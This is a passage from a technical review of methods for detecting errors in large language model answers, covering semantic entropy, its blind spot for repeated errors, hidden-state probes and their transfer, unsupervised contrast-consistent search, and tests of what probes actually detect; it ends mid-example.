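For LLaMA-7B, Chen and colleagues found that more samples improved detection up to about 15 and made little difference after that. Small samples also miss rare answers. A meaning with a probability of 0.05 is absent from ten samples about 60 per cent of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares small samples with 100 answers per question and finds that these omissions usually make discrete semantic entropy too low. The paper proposes a correction for unseen meanings, but this can overshoot when a rare meaning happens to appear early.

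Generating the samples takes most of the time, and grouping them by meaning adds to it. Ten answers with ten different meanings require 45 comparisons, each in both directions, while ten answers that agree require nine. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that needs fewer samples. The SEP probe described earlier, from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), needs no sampling once it is trained.

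### Errors that every sample repeats

Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy has this limit. They designed it to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random draw, and exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the greedy answer all had the same wrong meaning. For four models on two sets of questions, they then tested how well several scores separated each type of error from correct answers:

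| Score | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

Semantic entropy is close to zero whenever the samples agree, so its result follows almost from the definition. The result can even fall below 0.5, because some correct answers vary more than these errors do. The other two rows are more informative. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token probabilities could in principle catch a wrong answer that every sample repeats, but here they did little better than guessing.

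Chen and colleagues tried to make confident errors less stable by capping the most extreme values in the hidden states during generation. This improved AUROC by at most 0.018. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses logits instead of probabilities, so two questions can get different scores even if each question's samples all agree.

Larger models do not seem to solve the problem. In Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in larger models. The exact share depends on the settings. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more alike than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

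Post-training may add to the problem by making answers less varied. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often all ten fell into one group. The effect varied greatly between models. The share rose from 1.0 per cent before post-training to 28.5 per cent after it for Qwen3-14B, but was only 5.5 per cent for a post-trained Llama model and 1.0 per cent for a Mistral one. It also depends on the grouping rule. In one test on TruthfulQA, the share was 40 per cent when Liu compared word pairs and 79 per cent with a measure of similarity in meaning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in stories, which was greater in larger models in most tests.

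A second model may help more than extra samples. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error only 9.6 per cent of the time. This is partly because Llama is larger and probably makes fewer errors overall.

### Questions with several answers

Sampling has the opposite problem when a question has many correct answers. A model asked to name a desert animal may give a different correct answer each time, and semantic entropy treats these answers the same way as different guesses at a date.

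*Why Don't You Know?* tested this by rewriting each of its 539 questions in two ways. One version accepted any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". On these questions, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The score for sequence probability fell just as far, from 0.58 to 0.42, so the problem is not confined to methods that use sampling.

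The other version left out a detail needed to answer the question, so the right response was to ask what the user meant. Measured uncertainty was often too low for these questions. A model can interpret a vague question the same way in every sample and give the same answer each time. When the researchers mixed these questions with the original ones, semantic entropy scored 0.44.

The content of the answers can help explain why they disagree. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model used the conflicting answers to classify the cause as either an ambiguous question or missing knowledge in the first model. Clarifying the question greatly reduced uncertainty in the cases attributed to ambiguity, but had little effect in those attributed to missing knowledge.

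## Training a probe on hidden states

Most of the scores described so far come from a fixed formula. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier trained on hidden states from answers that researchers have already marked right or wrong. It learns which patterns in those states go with errors.

### The procedure

Building a probe takes six steps:

1. Have the model answer a few hundred or a few thousand questions.
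2. Label each answer right or wrong, for example by comparing it with an answer key.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, such as layer 16 of 32 and the last token of the answer.
4. Save the hidden state at that point, which gives one vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers per answer.
5. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the vector.
6. Measure its AUROC on questions it has not seen.

The sixth step matters because the vectors are so long. With 400 answers and 4,096 numbers for each, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the right answers from the wrong ones, even if the labels are random, so success on the training data means very little. All answers to one question should go into the same part of the data, or the probe may just learn to recognize the question. Choosing the layer also requires separate data. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, tries every layer and keeps the one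 with the highest AUROC on a development set.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most software adds a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

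A simpler method takes the difference between the two average hidden states:

w = (average h of correct answers) − (average h of wrong answers)

The score of a new answer is w·h. This needs no fitting, but it can go wrong when the hidden states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and both rose with the length of the answer:

| Answer | Correct? | Hidden state | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probability |
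|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.88 |
| B | yes | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.88 |
| C | yes | (5, 4) | 5 | 0.88 |
| D | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.12 |
| E | no | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.12 |
| F | no | (4, 4) | 4 | 0.12 |

The correct answers average (3, 2) and the wrong ones (2, 2), so the difference of means is (1, 0) and the score is the first number. This score ranks six of the nine pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.67. The groups are separated by the gap between the two numbers, the first minus the second, which is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Logistic regression with a light penalty moves towards weights that measure this gap. The last column uses w = (4, −4) and b = −2, which ranks all nine pairs correctly.

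Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers vary together within each group. This gives less weight to directions with much unrelated variation. All three methods draw a flat boundary between right and wrong. A small neural network can learn a curved boundary but is more likely to overfit.

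### From supplied statements to the model's own answers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced SAPLMA, a classifier that uses a language model's hidden states to predict whether a statement is true. They collected 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For five of the topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34 instead of 1. The language models processed these statements but did not generate them. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, trained on five topics and tested on the sixth.

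Half the statements were true. The classifier's average accuracy was 71 per cent for OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, and 83 per cent for LLaMA2-7b. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54 per cent. The same classifier trained on vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, also got 54 per cent, so the wording alone was not enough. Accuracy for LLaMA2-7b ranged from 69 per cent on chemical elements to 92 per cent on cities.

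Some examples show what the probe adds to token probabilities. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" more than 10,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the first is a common phrase. SAPLMA scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.62.

The results were weaker on 245 statements that OPT itself generated. The probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64 per cent, because it classified too many plausible statements as true. Raising its threshold to about 0.88, a value chosen using 30 per cent of the new statements, increased accuracy to 71 per cent.

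In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on freely written answers, using four models and ten data sets, and studied which token's hidden state the probes should read. Earlier probes mostly used the last token of the answer. But if a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the last token may come long after "Hartford", the only word that decides whether the answer is right. They therefore had a language model pick out the exact answer, and read the hidden state at its last token.

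The table compares AUROCs for two 7- to 8-billion-parameter chat models on trivia, on sentences that test whether a model resolves pronouns by gender stereotype, and on maths problems.

| Score | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, pronouns | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, pronouns | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole answer | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
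| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe worked best at the exact answer in every column. Using that position also helped the logits on trivia and maths, so part of the improvement comes from the choice of position rather than from hidden states. The probe's remaining advantage was only 0.04 for Llama 3 on trivia, but at least 0.32 on the pronoun sentences. Finding the exact answer takes an extra call to a language model, which the reported AUROCs don't reflect.

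When Orgad and colleagues tested these probes on data sets they weren't trained on, the probes rarely beat the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens, which requires no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers also counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success, which makes transfer look better than it would be in use.

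They also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognize the pattern of answers from a single hidden state. Questions with more than ten different answers were easy to recognize, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. Questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time were much harder (0.59 to 0.67). Errors that a model repeats, which sampling cannot catch, seem to produce a weaker signal in the hidden states as well.

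The probe could sometimes identify a right answer that the model seldom gave. When Orgad and colleagues used it to choose among the 30 samples, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model showed no tendency to generate the correct answer. The probe made little difference on questions that the model already answered mostly correctly.

### Which layer to read

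The best layer to probe varies by model. SAPLMA did best at layer 16 of 32 for LLaMA2-7b and layer 20 of 32 for OPT, but on statements that OPT wrote, it did best at layer 28. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the change. Orgad and colleagues found that the middle and later layers usually worked best. In the first layers, the model has combined little information from different words, and the last layers are more specialized in predicting the next token.

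The exact layer may not matter much within the right region. In Di Cicco's study of code, described below, the average AUROC in cross-validation varied only from 0.873 to 0.878 across the last eight layers of a 36-layer model. The exact position can also matter little for some purposes. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) fitted logistic regressions to 12 models and found the same trends at three token positions and at two points inside each layer.

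### Before the first word

In Orgad and colleagues' table, the probe at the end of the question had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82, before the model had written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) examines this more closely for computer programs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 444 programming tasks and passed the tests on 40 per cent of them. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which tasks it would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

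Prompt length could explain part of this, since longer tasks may be harder. The number of tokens in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.657 on its own, and more flexible classifiers did no better. To control for length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the predictions and trained the probe on what was left. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842.

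Di Cicco split the tasks into training and test sets 50 times, and each time chose the layer and penalty strength using only the training set. The published margin of ±0.008 covers only the variation between these splits. Accounting for the small sample of 444 tasks would widen it to roughly ±0.035, but the probe would still far outperform prompt length.

It is less certain what the probe picked up. It may have picked up signs of a hard task other than length, which remain after the effect of length is removed (see the next section). The model also had only 1,024 tokens for each attempt, so some failures may be programs that were cut off.

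A probe that reads only the prompt's hidden states can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, because those states are identical in every run. At best, it can estimate how often the model will succeed, which is enough to send a difficult task to a stronger model before the first model starts to answer.

### Training without an answer key

Labeling data is often the most expensive part of training a probe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

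The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records a hidden state for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally it trains a linear probe that turns each state into a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". The loss for one question is

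loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Setting every probability to 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is near zero. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. When both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The estimated probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋.

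On ten data sets, the method answered 71.2 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. It also remained accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions. For UnifiedQA, such prompts cut the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not reduce the probe's. However, the loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", and Burns and colleagues used whichever side gave the higher accuracy.

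However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many other properties satisfy the same condition. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 to questions with the property and the reverse to all the others. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, even though the probe contains no information about the answers.

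This proves only that such probes would have a perfect loss, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. In experiments, training often did find them. The researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, while in many runs it identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe learned her opinion instead of the review's tone. Unsupervised training finds whatever feature is most prominent, and without labels nobody can be sure which feature that is.

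The probe in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (SEP) also needs no answer key, but it is trained to predict a specific label, high or low semantic entropy. For each training question, the researchers sample ten answers and compute their semantic entropy. They then split the questions into high and low groups at the cutoff that minimizes the total squared distance between each value and its group's average. Entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.6, for example, would be split between 0.3 and 1.2. A logistic regression then predicts the label from the hidden state of one further answer, read either at the end of the question or near the end of the answer.

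Semantic entropy probes carried over to new sets of questions better than probes trained on correctness, although sampling several answers was still more accurate. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in hidden states than truth because uncertainty is a property of the model, while truth depends on the outside world. Because these probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect one would miss the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses.

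### Finding false details in long text

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it, to show which parts of a long text need checking. The probes were trained to detect invented names, dates, citations and other specific details, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

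Models wrote long answers to questions about science, law, famous people and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and marked whether it had support. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84 per cent. In a separate test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 81 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged details. It also counted a detail as false when the search found too little information, so the probe may partly learn to flag obscure facts.

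The probe is a logistic regression on each token's hidden state, taken about 95 per cent of the way up the network. In "born in 2002", every token is labelled "false", though perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens probabilities of being false of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The loss summed over all four is 6.32, mostly from the three tokens that aren't wrong, while the loss on the highest probability alone is 0.11. Obeso and colleagues start with the token-by-token loss, which is easier to learn from, and gradually shift to the loss on the highest probability.

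For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training small additions to the model's weights together with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. Because this training also changes the model that writes the text, the researchers added a penalty to keep the change small. Probes trained on long text worked well on short answers, but probes trained on short answers did poorly on long text. A probe on one model could also detect errors in text written by another, which suggests that some of the signal comes from the text and not from how the model produced it.

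### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Reasoning is harder to check in this way, because a step can look wrong and still lead to the right answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) therefore defined the failing step by whether the model could still reach the right answer afterwards. They cut the reasoning traces of two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) into steps of at least 400 tokens, and had the model continue several times from various points in each wrong trace. The failing step is the one after which the share of correct continuations never again exceeds 10 per cent. Some wrong traces have no such step, because the model could not solve the problem from the start or could still have recovered at the end.

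A probe trained on the correctness of final answers detected wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. For the larger model, the probe was more likely to miss wrong traces that had gone irreversibly wrong. It missed 81 per cent of those with a failing step, giving them a score of at least 0.5, compared with 47 per cent of those that were still recoverable.

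Locating the failing step was harder still. Failing steps typically come 70 to 75 per cent of the way through a trace, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always points to the same fraction of the trace. A probe trained to find the step in the smaller model's traces did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several probes did slightly better than the rule in one of two set-ups. The data may be part of the problem, since the labels depend on as few as four continuations at each point, and for about half the traces the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier one.

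Detecting faulty reasoning with a probe does not necessarily make it easier to correct. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had models pause during maths problems and ask a question about their own reasoning. A probe on the hidden states before and after the question predicted how often the model would reach the right answer, even before the model received a reply. But when low probe scores triggered a reply and a rewrite of the current step, the intervention spoiled correct reasoning as often as it fixed wrong reasoning.

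### Balanced labels and transfer to new questions

A probe might transfer poorly to new data because the model has no general signal of correctness, because a linear probe is too simple to read such a signal, or because the probe has learned a shortcut that works only on its training set. For example, if correct answers to trivia questions happen to be shorter, a probe can do well by estimating length. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to rule out such shortcuts by changing what the probe predicts.

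They add the word "True" or "False" after the model's answer and train the probe to predict whether this word is right. There are four classes of equal size:

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong answers have the label 1, and the rest have the label 0. The length or style of an answer therefore doesn't predict the label by itself, and neither does the added word, so the probe has to combine information from the answer and the added word.

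The researchers used three chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each model gave 32 answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and a program checked the answers against the answer key. The probe was a neural network with three hidden layers that read the hidden state at the added word. The researchers used other TriviaQA questions to choose which of the model's layers it read. Without further training, they tested it on HaluEval, another set of questions, and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. For comparison, they trained an ordinary probe of the same design to predict correctness from the last token of the answer.

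| Model | Questions | Four-class probe (AUROC) | Ordinary probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On the two new sets, the four-class probe had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 for HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 for PopQA, and beat the ordinary probe in five of six cases. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe was better than the four-class probe on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere, as one would expect if it had learned shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. Qwen does not fit this pattern, because its ordinary probe was already poor on TriviaQA.

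However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the four-class probe reads the hidden state at the added word and the ordinary probe reads it at the end of the answer. The model may do extra work at "True" or "False" that makes correctness easier to read there. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training an ordinary probe at the added word, which would separate the effect of the labels from that of the position. The position clearly has some effect. When they moved the four-class probe to the end of the answer, it still worked for Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.70, but was no better than chance for Llama and Qwen. Some of the test sets also differed. Gemma's four-class result on HaluEval comes from 856 answers, and its ordinary result comes from 2,572.

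Balancing the classes does not fully prevent shortcuts either. Suppose 70 per cent of short answers are correct but only 30 per cent of long ones. A probe that predicts 1 for a short answer followed by "True" and for a long answer followed by "False" will be right 70 per cent of the time, using only length and the added word. A neural network can learn such a combination, and Bhandari and colleagues list this as an open problem. The better transfer to new questions suggests that the probe relied less on such shortcuts, but this evidence is indirect.

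This also complicates a second finding, that the neural network did better than linear probes. On TriviaQA it beat LDA, the best linear probe, by 0.05 to 0.10, and it led in five of the six tests on new questions. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports an advantage for non-linear probes, on individual tokens in longer text. But Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue that simple probes are sufficient and that linear methods often look worse because researchers estimate the covariance matrix from too little data. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by fitting LDA to all 643,000 to 1.2 million training examples. Compared with using 20,000 examples, this narrowed the gap between LDA and the neural network by 41 per cent for Llama and 25 per cent for Qwen. The rest of the gap could come from a non-linear signal of correctness, or from the network's ability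 to combine length with the added word.

PopQA was the hardest test for two further reasons. Many of its questions contain ambiguous names, and Llama responded to 22 per cent of them by asking which person or thing the user meant. The program marked these replies as wrong, although they contain no false claim, and the TriviaQA training data included very few of them. The signal that carried over to PopQA was also spread across more of the hidden state. When the researchers kept only the 64 strongest of Gemma's 2,304 directions, the probe retained 95 per cent of its advantage over guessing on HaluEval but only 56 per cent on PopQA. With 16 directions, the advantage on PopQA disappeared.

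## What hidden-state probes detect

A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 uses a pattern in the hidden states that correlates with correct answers, but the AUROC doesn't show what the pattern is. It might reflect whether the answer is true, how familiar the subject is, how hard the question is, or how the answer is worded. A probe that detects hard questions will flag correct answers to them along with wrong ones, and a probe that detects familiar subjects will miss wrong answers that repeat popular myths.

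Three tests help to tell these possibilities apart:

| What the probe reads | Can it tell right from wrong answers to one question? | Do another model's hidden states work as well? | Does the text alone work as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the answer | yes | only if that model has the same knowledge | rarely |
| Familiarity of the subject | no | partly | partly |
| Difficulty of the question | no | mostly | mostly |
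| Wording of the answer | yes | yes | yes |

### Hidden knowledge

The best evidence that hidden states reflect truth comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contain more facts than their output reveals. It measures knowledge of a fact by collecting many answers to one question, pairing every correct answer with every wrong one, and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, using only token probabilities, or internal, such as a probe's output. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers better than any external one.

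One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
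| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model gives "BMW" a probability of about three quarters, but the probe ranks the two correct answers highest. The probe's scores are useful only for ranking, because the highest is 0.465 and a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The training and test questions had no subjects or answers in common, so the probe could not learn the facts from its training data. On average, the probe ordered 40 per cent more pairs correctly than the best external score did. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma, 48 per cent for Mistral 7B and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 per cent. P(True)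 was always the best external score, and Llama's gap would have been much larger without it.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer by hand, and for 9 per cent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random ranking of one correct and ten wrong answers puts the correct one first about 9 per cent of the time. Luck is less likely for questions with more distinct wrong answers.

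The practical gain was small. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 per cent, while picking the one with the highest sequence probability raised it to 22.3 per cent. A perfect choice among the samples would have reached 44.3 per cent.

The comparison also favours the probe in one respect. By definition, hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tried only three, none of which was trained on labelled answers.

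### A good ranking behind a bad answer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, examined how much of such a gap requires access to hidden states. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent, but a linear probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964.

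The logit of "YES" minus that of "NO", which requires no probe, already had an AUROC of 0.887, so this is not a clear case of hidden knowledge. Suppose the difference is 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions, and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. The order is perfect, but the model answers "YES" all four times because every difference is above zero. A cutoff of 3.5 instead of 0 would correct both errors. In the experiment, moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

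The probe added even less for larger models. Its lead over the logit difference was 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.010 for the 4-billion model, and 0.008 for the 8-billion model.

This shows that a wrong answer is poor evidence that the right one is missing from the output probabilities. It does not explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure depends only on the order of the answers, which a new cutoff can't change.

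Villuri and colleagues also tested how much the probe relied on the conclusion alone by removing the premises. Its AUROC was still 0.817, compared with 0.962 on the full prompts. Many false conclusions evidently look implausible by themselves. But on a set of false conclusions that used the same words as the true ones and swapped who did what to whom, the probe's AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. A difference this large is hard to explain unless the hidden states reflect some comparison between the premises and the conclusion.

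Wording was a bigger problem when the models wrote the conclusions themselves. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

### Familiarity and recall

A model may also answer wrongly because it has learned a misleading association. If it says Sydney is the capital of Australia, the two names probably occurred together many times in its training text. A model that makes up a birthplace for an obscure footballer has no such association to draw on. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) call these associated and unassociated hallucinations.

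They found that unassociated errors form distinct clusters in the hidden states and so are fairly easy to detect. The hidden states of associated errors largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detection methods fail on them. On this evidence, a probe mostly detects whether the model is recalling something it learned, and recall produces similar hidden states whether what it learned is right or wrong. That would also explain why Orgad and colleagues' probes had trouble recognizing errors that a model repeats, while Obeso and colleagues' probes were good at finding invented names and dates.

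Researchers have also found features that respond to familiar names, where a feature is a direction in the hidden state that becomes active for one kind of input. Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features for known entities in Gemma 2 that suppress refusals (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2025). A later study found the same in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such a feature could prevent needless refusals, but it could also cause errors. A famous physicist's name might activate it even when the question is about his grandmother, and the model would then guess instead of declining.

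Kazei's own experiments show that a hidden-state direction associated with refusal affects whether the model attempts an answer but has little to do with whether it has the necessary knowledge. Of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. When Kazei pushed the hidden state along this direction, most of the wrong answers began like refusals, although only about a third became complete refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers intact.

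If refusals are counted as errors, a probe can get a good AUROC by predicting that the model is about to write "I don't know", even if the probe contains no information about which of the model's actual answers are false.

### Question difficulty

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If a probe detects difficulty, another model's hidden states should therefore work nearly as well as those of the model answering the question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They recorded hidden states at the end of each question and trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own states, and others used the states of another chat model or of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't generate answers.

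On the full test sets, the models' own states offered little or no advantage. Only Gemma's did better than the alternatives, by 0.017 to 0.021 in AUROC on three sets of factual questions. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they may contain a richer description of the question. None of the three models' own states had an advantage on the two sets of maths problems.

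In this test, any two models were both right or both wrong on at least roughly three quarters of the questions, so a probe could predict Llama's success from signs that Gemma would succeed. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states then predicted its success better than another model's states did in all nine comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034. On maths problems, they still had no consistent advantage, with differences from −0.060 to +0.012. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what a particular model happened to learn, while the difficulty of a maths problem is mostly visible in the problem itself.

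The factual advantage is real but very small. The reported figure of about 5 per cent is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not five percentage points. The two sets of figures imply that the AUROC of the models' own states was only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers. At the best layers the advantage was as much as 0.08, but the AUROC for these three models stayed below 0.6.

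The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong, any sign that Gemma will succeed is misleading when used to predict Llama's success. Part of the measured advantage may come from this misleading signal instead of from useful information in Llama's states. Either way, the hidden states contain some information specific to one model, but most of what the probes use on ordinary test sets is common to several models.

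Probes have had mixed results against predictors based on the question. Kazei compared probes with predictors that used the question's words, length, year, subject and a label for its expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points higher over all 784 questions, which is within the variation between test splits. For Llama 3.2 3B, the lead was 21 to 25 points on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, and most of it remained when Kazei left out refusals. Llama's developers had trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that the models tended to answer confidently but wrongly. This training might have strengthened the probe's signal, but nobody has tested this directly.

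### Two answers to the same question

A cleaner way to rule out difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to one question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly nine times out of ten and a hard one correctly once out of ten. A detector gives every answer to the hard question a risk of 0.9 and every answer to the easy one a risk of 0.1. There are 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which makes 100 pairs:

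- In 81 pairs, the wrong answer is to the hard question and the right one to the easy question, so the detector orders them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question, so they tie and count half.
- In one pair, the wrong answer is to the easy question and the right one to the hard question, so the detector orders them incorrectly.

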